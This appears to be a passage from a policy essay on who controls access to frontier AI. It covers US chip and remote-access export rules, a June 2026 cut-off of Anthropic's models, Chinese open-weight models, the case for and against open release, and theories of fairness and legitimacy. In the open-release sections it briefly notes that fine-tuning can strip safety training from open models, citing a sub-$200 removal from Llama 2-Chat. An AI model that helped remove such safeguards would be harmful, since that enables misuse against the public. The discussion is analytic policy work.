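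American policy since then has favoured exports. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) lists reducing the world's reliance on AI from "adversarial nations" as one aim. In January 2026 the administration even let China buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, in quantities up to half the number bought for use in the United States. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that China could buy as many as 850,000 (CNAS, 2026). Actual sales may be far lower, but that maximum is 17 times the basic allowance that the Diffusion Rule would have given India.

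### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies have also used American chips without importing any. The ban on selling them the best chips also covers their foreign subsidiaries, as BIS confirmed in guidance summarised in CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But BIS had said since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia as long as somebody else owned them.

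A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Here is how it works, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

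- "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. By CSIS's conversions this is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a company in the middle group import each year without a licence.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer across several buildings.
- The rule still applies if the operator takes on the Chinese customer after the chips arrive.
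- Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might end up in China. It exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore need a US licence to buy chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one.

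By controlling the chips, BIS does not have to argue that using a computer from abroad is itself an export, which was the weakest part of its June order against Anthropic. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), says the rule narrows the agency's old position but does not entirely overturn it. The procedure was also better, because BIS published the rule and is accepting comments until 19 January, whereas in June it sent a private letter. Oddly, BIS's press release (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

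The November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the special export category for model weights, so the United States no longer has a general licensing rule written for weights. The June order showed, however, that it may find other legal grounds for restricting a model.

### What the rule may do to Moonshot and Z.AI

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take a year or more per major model if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot's competitor Z.AI has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation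 and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

Both forecasts come from people close to companies with an interest in the outcome. Moonshot's also depends on a complete cut-off, but BIS can still grant licences and the threshold allows small rentals. Chinese developers may also find ways to manage with less computing power. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs like one three or four times the size.

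A longer gap between releases would affect everyone who relies on these models. Suppose each new Kimi model matches a four-month-old closed model when it comes out. Users would then fall up to ten months behind if a new Kimi model came out every six months, and up to 16 months behind if one came out every year. The United States can't withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded, but it may be able to delay the next one by controlling chips.

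Some other customers may benefit. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, to $7.19 an hour, according to an index cited by The Business Times. Data centres in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. If the rule caused part of that fall, it moved some computing from Chinese developers to other customers who could pay for it.

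### Foreign reactions to the June 2026 cut-off

When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, friendly countries lost access along with hostile ones. Three days later, France's Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Affairs, a government advisory body, called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch". Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report, that Europeans had long assumed access to frontier AI was commercially stable and politically neutral. Access soon returned, but foreign customers had learned that a single letter could stop it.

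One response is to build a sovereign model, which a country's own institutions develop or run so that no foreign government can switch it off. Sarvam's models in India are an example. But a country that wants its own frontier model must compete with companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing, and it will probably need American chips. A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute says countries should build sovereign AI where they can, but that they can't realistically compete with the superpowers in every area.

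Sovereignty can also mean using worse tools. Alex Karp, chief executive of the American software company Palantir, told a French journal that Europe risks choosing technology for political rather than operational reasons, and Fried agrees that excluding foreign suppliers can weaken an army. A government can limit the damage by buying the best foreign model for everyday work and keeping a weaker domestic one as a backup for the tax office, hospitals and the power grid. This works only if staff regularly test switching between the models and the software can run on either, which is why Fried wants buyers to consider portability as well as performance.

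### Bargaining with minerals, energy and machines

Countries without frontier models can own resources that AI companies need. The Lowy commentary suggests that Australia use its critical minerals and renewable energy to win a place in the AI supply chain, and work with similar countries. This applies Farrell and Newman's idea of chokepoints in the other direction, with a smaller country using its control of a supply to bargain with a larger one.

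However, a mining embargo might take months to affect chip production, and buyers could use that time to find other suppliers. Commerce, by contrast, stopped the use of Fable 5 in one evening. Energy is more useful to a country as something to offer than as a threat. Carnegie thinks American companies would have to build data centres more slowly without the electricity available in Australia, Canada and Norway. A host government could make guaranteed access to the models one of its conditions for providing land and power.

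The Netherlands and Japan are in a stronger position because their companies make machines that chip factories can't easily replace. Carnegie warned that if Washington restricted its allies too severely, these two countries might stop helping it keep such machines from China, or even relax their existing controls. Doing so would seriously harm their own interests, since both rely on the United States for defence. They should probably use their leverage to get written guarantees in advance.

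### Relying on Chinese open models

A country can also download a Chinese open-weight model. These models are spreading abroad, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off an argument in the United States about banning them (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Fried quotes a CNAS estimate that at least seven Chinese developers now make highly capable systems.

Chinese open-weight models appeal to foreign governments worried about a kill switch, but a government that adopts them would still depend on China for the next version. Chinese companies could stop publishing their best models, by choice or on their government's orders, and within a year or two the adopting country would be running outdated AI. It would have time to adjust, which Anthropic's customers did not have in June.

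The model will also reflect its developer's choices about what to discuss and how. A user with the weights can change some of this with further training, though finding hidden problems takes considerable skill. A government that builds its services on Chinese models may also displease the United States, which could respond with trade measures or chip restrictions.

### What open weights give away, and what they don't

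Open release is the only method where nobody chooses the users. In the terms of the fisheries analysis, everyone who downloads the model gets the rights of access and withdrawal and the right to manage their own copy, and nobody can exclude anyone else.

Running the model in the file takes expensive hardware. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.4, needs 750 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone if each parameter takes up one byte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least ten chips, which would cost about $260,000 a year at $3 per chip-hour. A model with 3 trillion parameters would need at least 38 chips, at about $1 million a year. One copy can serve many people, so a ministry or a large university can afford this, but the researcher in Nairobi cannot.

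She would have to use a smaller model or rent access from a company that runs the large one. That company can refuse her, but a refusal would do little harm because many others can offer the same model. A government that wants to avoid depending on such companies needs its own chips and engineers who can keep the system running, so chip licences still limit what it can do with an open-weight model.

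### The case for releasing the most capable models

The best argument for open release is that it prevents a small group from having powerful AI to itself. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made this case in the Wall Street Journal, calling for a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". The Australian analyst David Wroe quotes and disputes him in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. Forethought's work on coups partly supports Zuckerberg, since it found that the danger from a small group depends on how much better its AI is than everyone else's.

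Open weights also protect people from mistakes and abuses by whoever would otherwise control access. If Fable 5's weights had been open, Anthropic could not have switched it off in June, and no official could have left a bank off a list of its users. Researchers can study an open model without its developer's permission, which matters most when their findings may embarrass the developer.

These benefits are largest for people outside the United States and China. Instead of open release, Wroe proposes careful regulation by accountable, elected governments. That is reasonable for Americans, at least when their government publishes its rules. But an Australian or a Kenyan can't vote for the government that regulates Anthropic, and has even less influence over the one that regulates Moonshot.

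### The case against

Wroe compares open release to arming all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hoping the good ones outshoot the bad ones. He doubts this would be stable, since nuclear strategists struggled to find a stable arrangement for just two players. Even if defenders eventually caught up, the world might first go through a period of "cyber and other security carnage".

Even rare malice becomes a serious problem at a global scale. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass harm, there would be 8,300 such people. Most would lack the chips or the competence to use a frontier model well, but better models reduce the competence they need. A user with the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards by training the model further.

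The developer also can't undo the release of an open model that proves dangerous. If a hosted model turns out to help people make a biological weapon, the company can block those requests within hours or withdraw the model. If the model is open, the company can only publish a warning, which may tell more people what the model can do. Users of an open model are protected from being cut off because the company can't disable their copies, but this also prevents it from shutting the model down in an emergency.

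Zuckerberg excluded biological threats from his argument, and Wroe takes this as a sign that the whole strategy is unreliable. That seems hasty, because defence is harder in some fields than in others. A software company can use an AI model to find and repair a flaw in days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Someone could sensibly want hacking tools to be open and biological ones to be closed. The harder problem is separating the two, because a general-purpose model comes as one file. A developer can filter biology out of a hosted model, but an open model has to lack the dangerous knowledge altogether, and still lack it after someone tries to train it back in.

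Defence isn't easy in computer security either. More copies of a powerful model would help defenders find flaws, but Project Glasswing showed that maintainers of open-source software already get more reports than they can handle.

The case for publishing a model some months after its closed equivalent is therefore much stronger than for publishing the most capable model in existence. The delay gives defenders time, and most users lose little by it. At present, the delay exists only because open developers happen to be a few months behind. If one of them took the lead, the American review would not delay its model, because the White House exempted open models.

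An American company that delays on its own achieves less if a Chinese company publishes an equally dangerous model the same week. Wroe proposes negotiating restraint with China, which seems right, though China would presumably want something in return, most obviously access to chips.

### An allied project

Allied governments could build and run frontier models with private companies and share access among themselves. This idea is often called a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose member states pay according to their national income. It would cost much more than CERN, which spends somewhat over a billion Swiss francs a year. By late 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year on computing alone.

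Intelsat may be a better precedent. The United States and its partners set it up in 1964 to run communications satellites, at a time when only the Americans and the Soviets could launch them. The United States led the project but shared ownership with its partners. An American company, Comsat, began with about 60% of the organisation, and its share fell as other countries joined and used the system more.

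For AI, the United States would have to give up its power to cut off partners on its own. Partners would need to vote on who gets access and to hold copies of the weights in data centres on their own territory, since the American government could ignore their votes if all the computers were in the United States. American companies would have to license their models to the project or compete with it. Every new site would increase the risk of theft, although the Diffusion Rule had already allowed companies to store advanced weights abroad in secure facilities.

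An alliance would also have to decide how to treat non-members. If only the 18 countries favoured by the Diffusion Rule took part, India and Kenya would again be outside. The members could reserve some of the alliance's computing power for outsiders, but without a vote, outsiders' access would still depend on the members' discretion.

### A treaty that trades access for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is another model. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let international inspectors check. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help from countries that already had it, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

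In an AI version of this bargain, most countries would agree not to train models above a certain size, or not to publish the weights of dangerous ones, and would open their large data centres to inspectors. In return, the leading countries would guarantee them good models and enough computing power to use those models. The Diffusion Rule offered a small version of this bargain by letting a country double its chip cap if it adopted American-style controls. But the US government wrote the terms alone and abandoned them four months later.

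This bargain would require even more of the leading countries than an allied project would. The United States and China would both have to join, because either could undermine the treaty by publishing a dangerous model, and because a country that gave up its own frontier model would be foolish to rely on only one of them. Both would also have to accept inspections and limits. The nuclear powers still have their weapons more than fifty years after promising to negotiate disarmament, and other countries will remember that when someone offers them a similar promise about AI.

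The benefits would also have to be hard to withdraw. A country with a foreign-built nuclear reactor can usually run it for a year or more on the fuel it has, even if it quarrels with the supplier, whereas a country that uses a hosted model loses access as soon as the provider closes its accounts. The leaders could solve much of this problem by placing chips and weights in the other countries, but those countries could then use the chips to break their own promise. Inspectors can find a large data centre fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell from outside what its chips are computing.

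The Lowy commentary proposes a global treaty that would include rules for distributing AI's windfalls. Sharing money instead of models would give the leading countries fewer security worries, but they would have to tax their AI companies to benefit foreigners, which few voters have been eager to support. A country that received only money would also still depend on the leading countries for the AI itself.

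Any of these promises would have to outlast the government that made it. An American president can offer other countries access by executive action, but the next president can withdraw it the same way. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

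## How the cases compare on fairness and legitimacy

A bank that can't get a new AI model might complain that the allocator shared it out unfairly. It might also complain that the allocator had no right to decide, which is a complaint about legitimacy. Either complaint can be justified without the other. For example, a company might share out a model more fairly than any parliament would, even though nobody had authorised the company to do so. A parliament might also pass an unfair law by a proper vote.

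### What would make an allocator legitimate

The oldest standard is authorisation by the people affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces it to John Locke, who held that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. AI companies meet this standard fairly well, since a customer who accepts Anthropic's terms has consented more explicitly than most citizens have to their government. David Hume objected that consent means little if a person can't realistically refuse. He compared the citizen to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. A customer with three other suppliers can realistically refuse a company's terms, but a hospital that depends on one model might not be able to. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought people should help make the rules they live under, as well as consent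 to them.

Published criteria for fairness and legitimacy come from the rule of law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged the June export order by four rule-of-law principles: people should know the rules, they should know them before they act, officials should have clear legal authority, and officials should treat like cases alike.

A decision should also come with reasons that the people who lose out could accept. Immanuel Kant asked whether everyone subject to a law could have consented to it, and John Rawls later asked whether all reasonable citizens could endorse a constitution's essentials. Keeping hackers out might pass such a test as a reason for restricting access, but hurting a competitor would not.

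The right to an independent appeal rests on the old legal principle that nobody should judge their own case. Hospitals are a useful precedent because they also have to ration something people badly need. *The four conditions of 'accountability for reasonableness'* summarises a well-known framework for hospitals by Norman Daniels and James Sabin. A hospital must base its decisions on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, it must publish those reasons, patients must be able to challenge a decision, and somebody must enforce the first three conditions. A hospital could meet all four conditions and still choose badly, but the patient would know its reasons and could challenge them.

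The remaining possible basis for legitimacy is good results. Jeremy Bentham thought a law was justified if it made people happier. Joseph Raz had a subtler version, in which an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by deciding for themselves. A small water company might well do better to trust an expert's choice of security tools. But in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) warns against treating good performance as a substitute for authorisation. Social media gave far more people a way to speak in public, but people still asked why a few companies should set the rules.

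### Why an unused power can matter

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that a doorkeeper may be able to shut any of them. Even if he never does, people get through only because he lets them. Pettit calls this domination, and it doesn't require ill will. For example, an employee whose boss can fire her whenever he likes depends on his continued kindness.

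His 1996 definition, quoted in *Digital Domination* (2025), has three parts. One person can interfere with another, can do so "with impunity and at will", and can do so in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

The provider of a hosted model can interfere with its customers. Whether it can do so at will depends on constraints such as a contract, a court or a competitor that would welcome the customer. Domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Anthropic had more power to interfere at will with Windsurf than OpenAI had with Cursor, which had a rich owner and a contract.

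It also matters which choices are affected. Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, which are those a person needs to function properly in their society, and he says these change with technology. His examples include the freedom to trade and to change jobs, so losing the tool with which someone earns a living might count as losing a basic liberty, while losing a chatbot that suggests recipes hardly would. AI companies could therefore come to dominate more people because more people need AI, even if the companies behave no worse than they do now.

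*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) derives a similar test from European human rights law. The danger is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. Windsurf faced most of these conditions for a few weeks. An ordinary ChatGPT subscriber does not, because they can switch to Claude or Gemini in a few minutes.

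Some philosophers, including Ian Carter, reject Pettit's view and think only interference, or the likelihood of it, reduces freedom. Suppose a software company has a 1% chance each year of losing access to the AI model it relies on, and the loss would cost it $1 million. On their view, the company faces an expected loss of about $10,000 a year, which is tolerable. Pettit could reply that the chance may be this low only because the company never criticises its supplier and never builds a product the supplier might want to build, and that the calculation leaves out these restrictions.

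Pettit's practical test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Anthropic's thanks to the administration during the June shutdown may have been sincere, but a company in that position could hardly have said anything else.

### What would make the shares fair

Suppose a public programme has four ways to divide its computing power among a clinic, a student and a drug company. The numbers are invented and measure how much each recipient would benefit from its share.

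| Plan | Clinic | Student | Drug company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 16 | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| C | 12 | 40 | 60 | 112 |
| D | 5 | 45 | 100 | 150 |

Someone who wants strictly equal shares has to choose A, even though all three get more under B. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives this as a standard objection to strict equality.

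*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) expresses a guaranteed minimum as a rule that every group's expected benefit must exceed some threshold. If the threshold is 11, the rule excludes A and D but doesn't rank B against C. The rule also provides no basis for setting the threshold at 11.

People who give the strictest priority to the worst off choose B, where the clinic does best. Those who only give extra weight to gains by people who have less could easily choose C, since the clinic loses 4 compared with B and the student gains 20. Utilitarians want the greatest total, so they choose D.

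Other principles concern what gives someone a claim. Karl Marx's phrase "to each according to his needs" would favour the clinic if lives depended on its access. Allocation by contribution would favour whoever produced the good or will do most with it. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (2026) describes a stronger view, usually associated with Robert Nozick, that how goods should be shared can't be separated from who made them. On that view Anthropic may give Claude to whomever it likes, though people whose writing helped to train Claude could reply that they made part of it.

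The eight cases mix these principles in odd ways. The Diffusion Rule gave Switzerland and India equal chip allowances, which were very unequal per person, so a rule of equal shares has to specify who gets an equal share. ChatGPT's free plan provides a minimum level of access, but nobody guarantees it. Project Glasswing chose partners by how many people an attack on them could harm. That is closer to seeking the greatest total benefit than to helping those most in need, because a rural hospital with no security staff needs help far more than JPMorganChase does. Hardly anyone gave priority to the worst off. The White House order's clause about rural hospitals and community banks comes closest, but it doesn't entitle them to anything.

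### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Who allocates, and by what criteria | Are the criteria public? | How fast can access end? | Appeal | Who gains | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, by how much harm an attack on the partner could do | Broadly at first; in detail since October | At once | None; applicants can reapply | Large software and infrastructure companies; people who install the repairs | Smaller security firms, especially at the start |
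| June export order | US Commerce Department, by nationality | No; the letter was private until the press got it | Within hours | Licence application or negotiation; one lawsuit, no ruling | Possible targets of cyberattacks, if the danger was real | Nearly all customers, most of them for about 19 days |
| White House list | Officials and developers, by unknown criteria | No | Unknown | None known | Approved organisations | Everyone else, until general release |
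| Pentagon dispute | Anthropic, by type of use; the Pentagon, by acceptance of its terms | Yes | About a week from ultimatum to designation | Two courts, which disagreed | Competing suppliers | Anthropic; people the military might watch or target |
| Prices and usage limits | AI companies, by ability to pay | List prices, yes; large contracts, no | At once | To the company itself | Anyone who can pay | People with little money |
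| Windsurf and Cursor | Suppliers that also compete, by who owns the customer | No general rule | 5 days; 76 days | None; Cursor's side negotiated | The suppliers' own tools | Independent toolmakers and their users |
| NAIRR and the IndiaAI Mission | Public bodies, by type of applicant and project | Mostly | When an award or lease ends | Varies; the state has some legal duties | Researchers and start-ups in the paying country | Foreigners; people without a project |
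| Chip licences | US Commerce Department, by country and customer | Yes | Usually months; installed chips keep running | Licence applications and public comments | American companies and close allies | Chinese companies; many poorer countries |

The White House list does worst on procedure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August and called the list perhaps the most consequential part of the process.

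Public programmes look better, but mainly in how they choose users. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) used AI models to help code the published terms of ten schemes that give academics access to frontier AI. Nine stated who was eligible, but six didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether anybody used it. In most of them, a researcher who won an award might still have needed their university's permission before starting work. A programme can therefore select users by open and sensible rules but leave them unsure what access they will have.

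### Defects that companies and governments share

Banks left out of Project Glasswing in April or off the White House list in September would have learned similarly little about why they were excluded. Under Pettit's "tough-luck test" for governments, which applies well to both cases, people who lose out should have reason to think that they were unlucky and that nobody rigged the decision against them. Without criteria or reasons, a rejected bank can't tell whether it was unlucky or had annoyed someone.

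Governments and AI companies also treat similar cases differently. The Cato Institute argued that if hacking skills justified the June order, the government should have sent letters to other developers too. Anthropic was also inconsistent in how it treated Windsurf and Cursor. Each decision had an explanation, but neither followed a rule that a customer could have read in advance.

The resemblance is partly technical. Whoever controls a hosted model can withdraw it in minutes with almost no effort, so a minister's order takes effect as quickly as a chief executive's. By contrast, if a government refuses the next shipment of chips, the machines already in a data centre keep working, which gives their owner time to argue.

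Companies and governments need different changes, however. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He thinks such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary but can't justify the company having that power. An appeals panel at Anthropic would have the same limit. It would still be worth having, because a rejected security firm probably cares more about getting a fair second review than about whether Anthropic should have the power to decide.

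The US government has an authorisation from Americans that Anthropic lacks, but the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the usual federal rules on public comment and court review. Foreign users lack these protections and also have no vote. Judges can generally still hear a claim that an agency broke the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, though such a claim is harder to win than an ordinary challenge to a poorly reasoned decision.

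Anthropic got independent judges to rule on the Pentagon's treatment of it. The final ruling in California took more than five months, and Anthropic could withstand the wait. Both parties to that case decide who gets access to AI. No user has yet won a ruling against a company or a government for cutting off access to a frontier model.

### Permission and equality in the market

Selling access at a published price does well by Pettit's standard, because buyers need nobody's permission and a provider that refuses a buyer loses the sale to a competitor.

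People without the money are in a weaker position. Pettit thinks a free society must give everyone enough resources to avoid depending on other people's charity, and a free chatbot is a kind of charity. Its users are like the employee with the kind boss, because OpenAI has been generous to them but can stop whenever it likes. A legal entitlement to basic AI would improve on this even if it provided the same chatbot, because withdrawing it would take an act of parliament rather than a company's decision.

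Pettit accepts a good deal of inequality. One free person may have a private plane and another a bus ticket, as long as neither has to defer to the other. By analogy, one company could have a thousand times as many AI agents as another without dominating it. This seems right for most work but too permissive for contests. If an insurer's agents can defeat almost any appeal its customers write, the customers have good reason to defer to the insurer, whatever their legal rights.

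Giving the customers more AI would only partly help, and they might gain more from having a say in how the insurer may use its own AI. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) uses the phrase "Right to AI" in roughly this sense, for AI systems that cities use to plan streets and public spaces. Residents would have the right to get information, participate and challenge decisions. OpenAI's version covers who can use the product, and could leave all decisions about the product with the people who make them now.

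### Where security and openness conflict

According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the question of who may use these models is moving out of open politics and into national security. Much of the resulting secrecy is avoidable. De Mooy points out that American export officials have for decades published the thresholds for controlling encryption, such as key length, while keeping their assessment methods secret. A threshold for AI is harder to write, because a model's hacking skill has no natural unit and developers can raise it after training. But officials could at least publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review and the kinds of organisation that qualify for early access.

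The conflict over revocation is harder to avoid, because whoever can shut down a dangerous model can also cut off a customer. Open weights remove both powers, and they can also let users strip out a model's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200. Kembery and colleagues note that releasing too much and restricting too much may both be hard to reverse.

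Pettit's theory suggests a way to reduce this conflict. He objects only to power that its holder can use at will. A police officer with a warrant can enter a house, but a judge has to approve the warrant first. Similarly, if a provider could cut off a customer only on stated grounds, and had to defend the decision to somebody independent, it could still stop an attack but would have much less power over everyone else. The provider would be constrained very little if it wrote the grounds, applied them and heard the complaints itself.

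### Whether emergencies justify discretion

The obvious reply is that procedures take time. A model could help someone attack a power grid before officials can hold a hearing, and any rules they write in advance will miss dangers nobody thought of. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter, both cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take a version of this argument seriously. They ask whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to people's lives is enormous, the evidence about what to do is sufficiently robust, and the democratic process is failing to act.

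Under these conditions, Anthropic had a stronger emergency case for Project Glasswing than the government had for the June order, though neither danger was clearly on the scale of a pandemic. In April, Anthropic had good evidence, and no public procedure existed for deciding who should get the model. In June, the government had a report of one bypass, which appeared minor in Anthropic's later tests. That an unelected company had the stronger case should trouble anyone who thinks elections settle the question of legitimacy. It should also trouble Anthropic's admirers, because the company judged for itself whether there was an emergency and might be wrong next time.

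Even a real emergency only justifies acting before the debate is over, not skipping it. In an earlier American export law, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress wanted the public to have a meaningful chance to comment on new export rules, including those that took effect immediately. De Mooy similarly proposes a maximum length for the White House's reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless the government named a legal power to stop it and gave its reasons.

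A time limit would not have changed much for most customers in June. If the order had lapsed after two weeks, it would have ended on 26 June, five days before the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. A review afterwards would have mattered more. Someone with access to the secret evidence would have decided whether the order was lawful and whether the danger justified it, and the next official to consider such a letter would have had to read that decision. The review would need to continue after access returned, or it would end without a ruling, as Legion LegalTech's lawsuit did.

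Review also comes too late for some users. A start-up that loses access to its model for a month may go out of business before a judge rules that it should have kept that access. Compensation would help, and having to pay it might make allocators more careful, but it might also make them too slow to act against a real attack.

The hardest problem is that AI emergencies recur. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 between June and November 2026. If each launch had triggered a new 30-day emergency, officials would have had emergency powers for most of that time. A limit on discretion therefore has to apply to the danger itself, so that nobody can start another 30 days whenever a developer releases a slightly better model.
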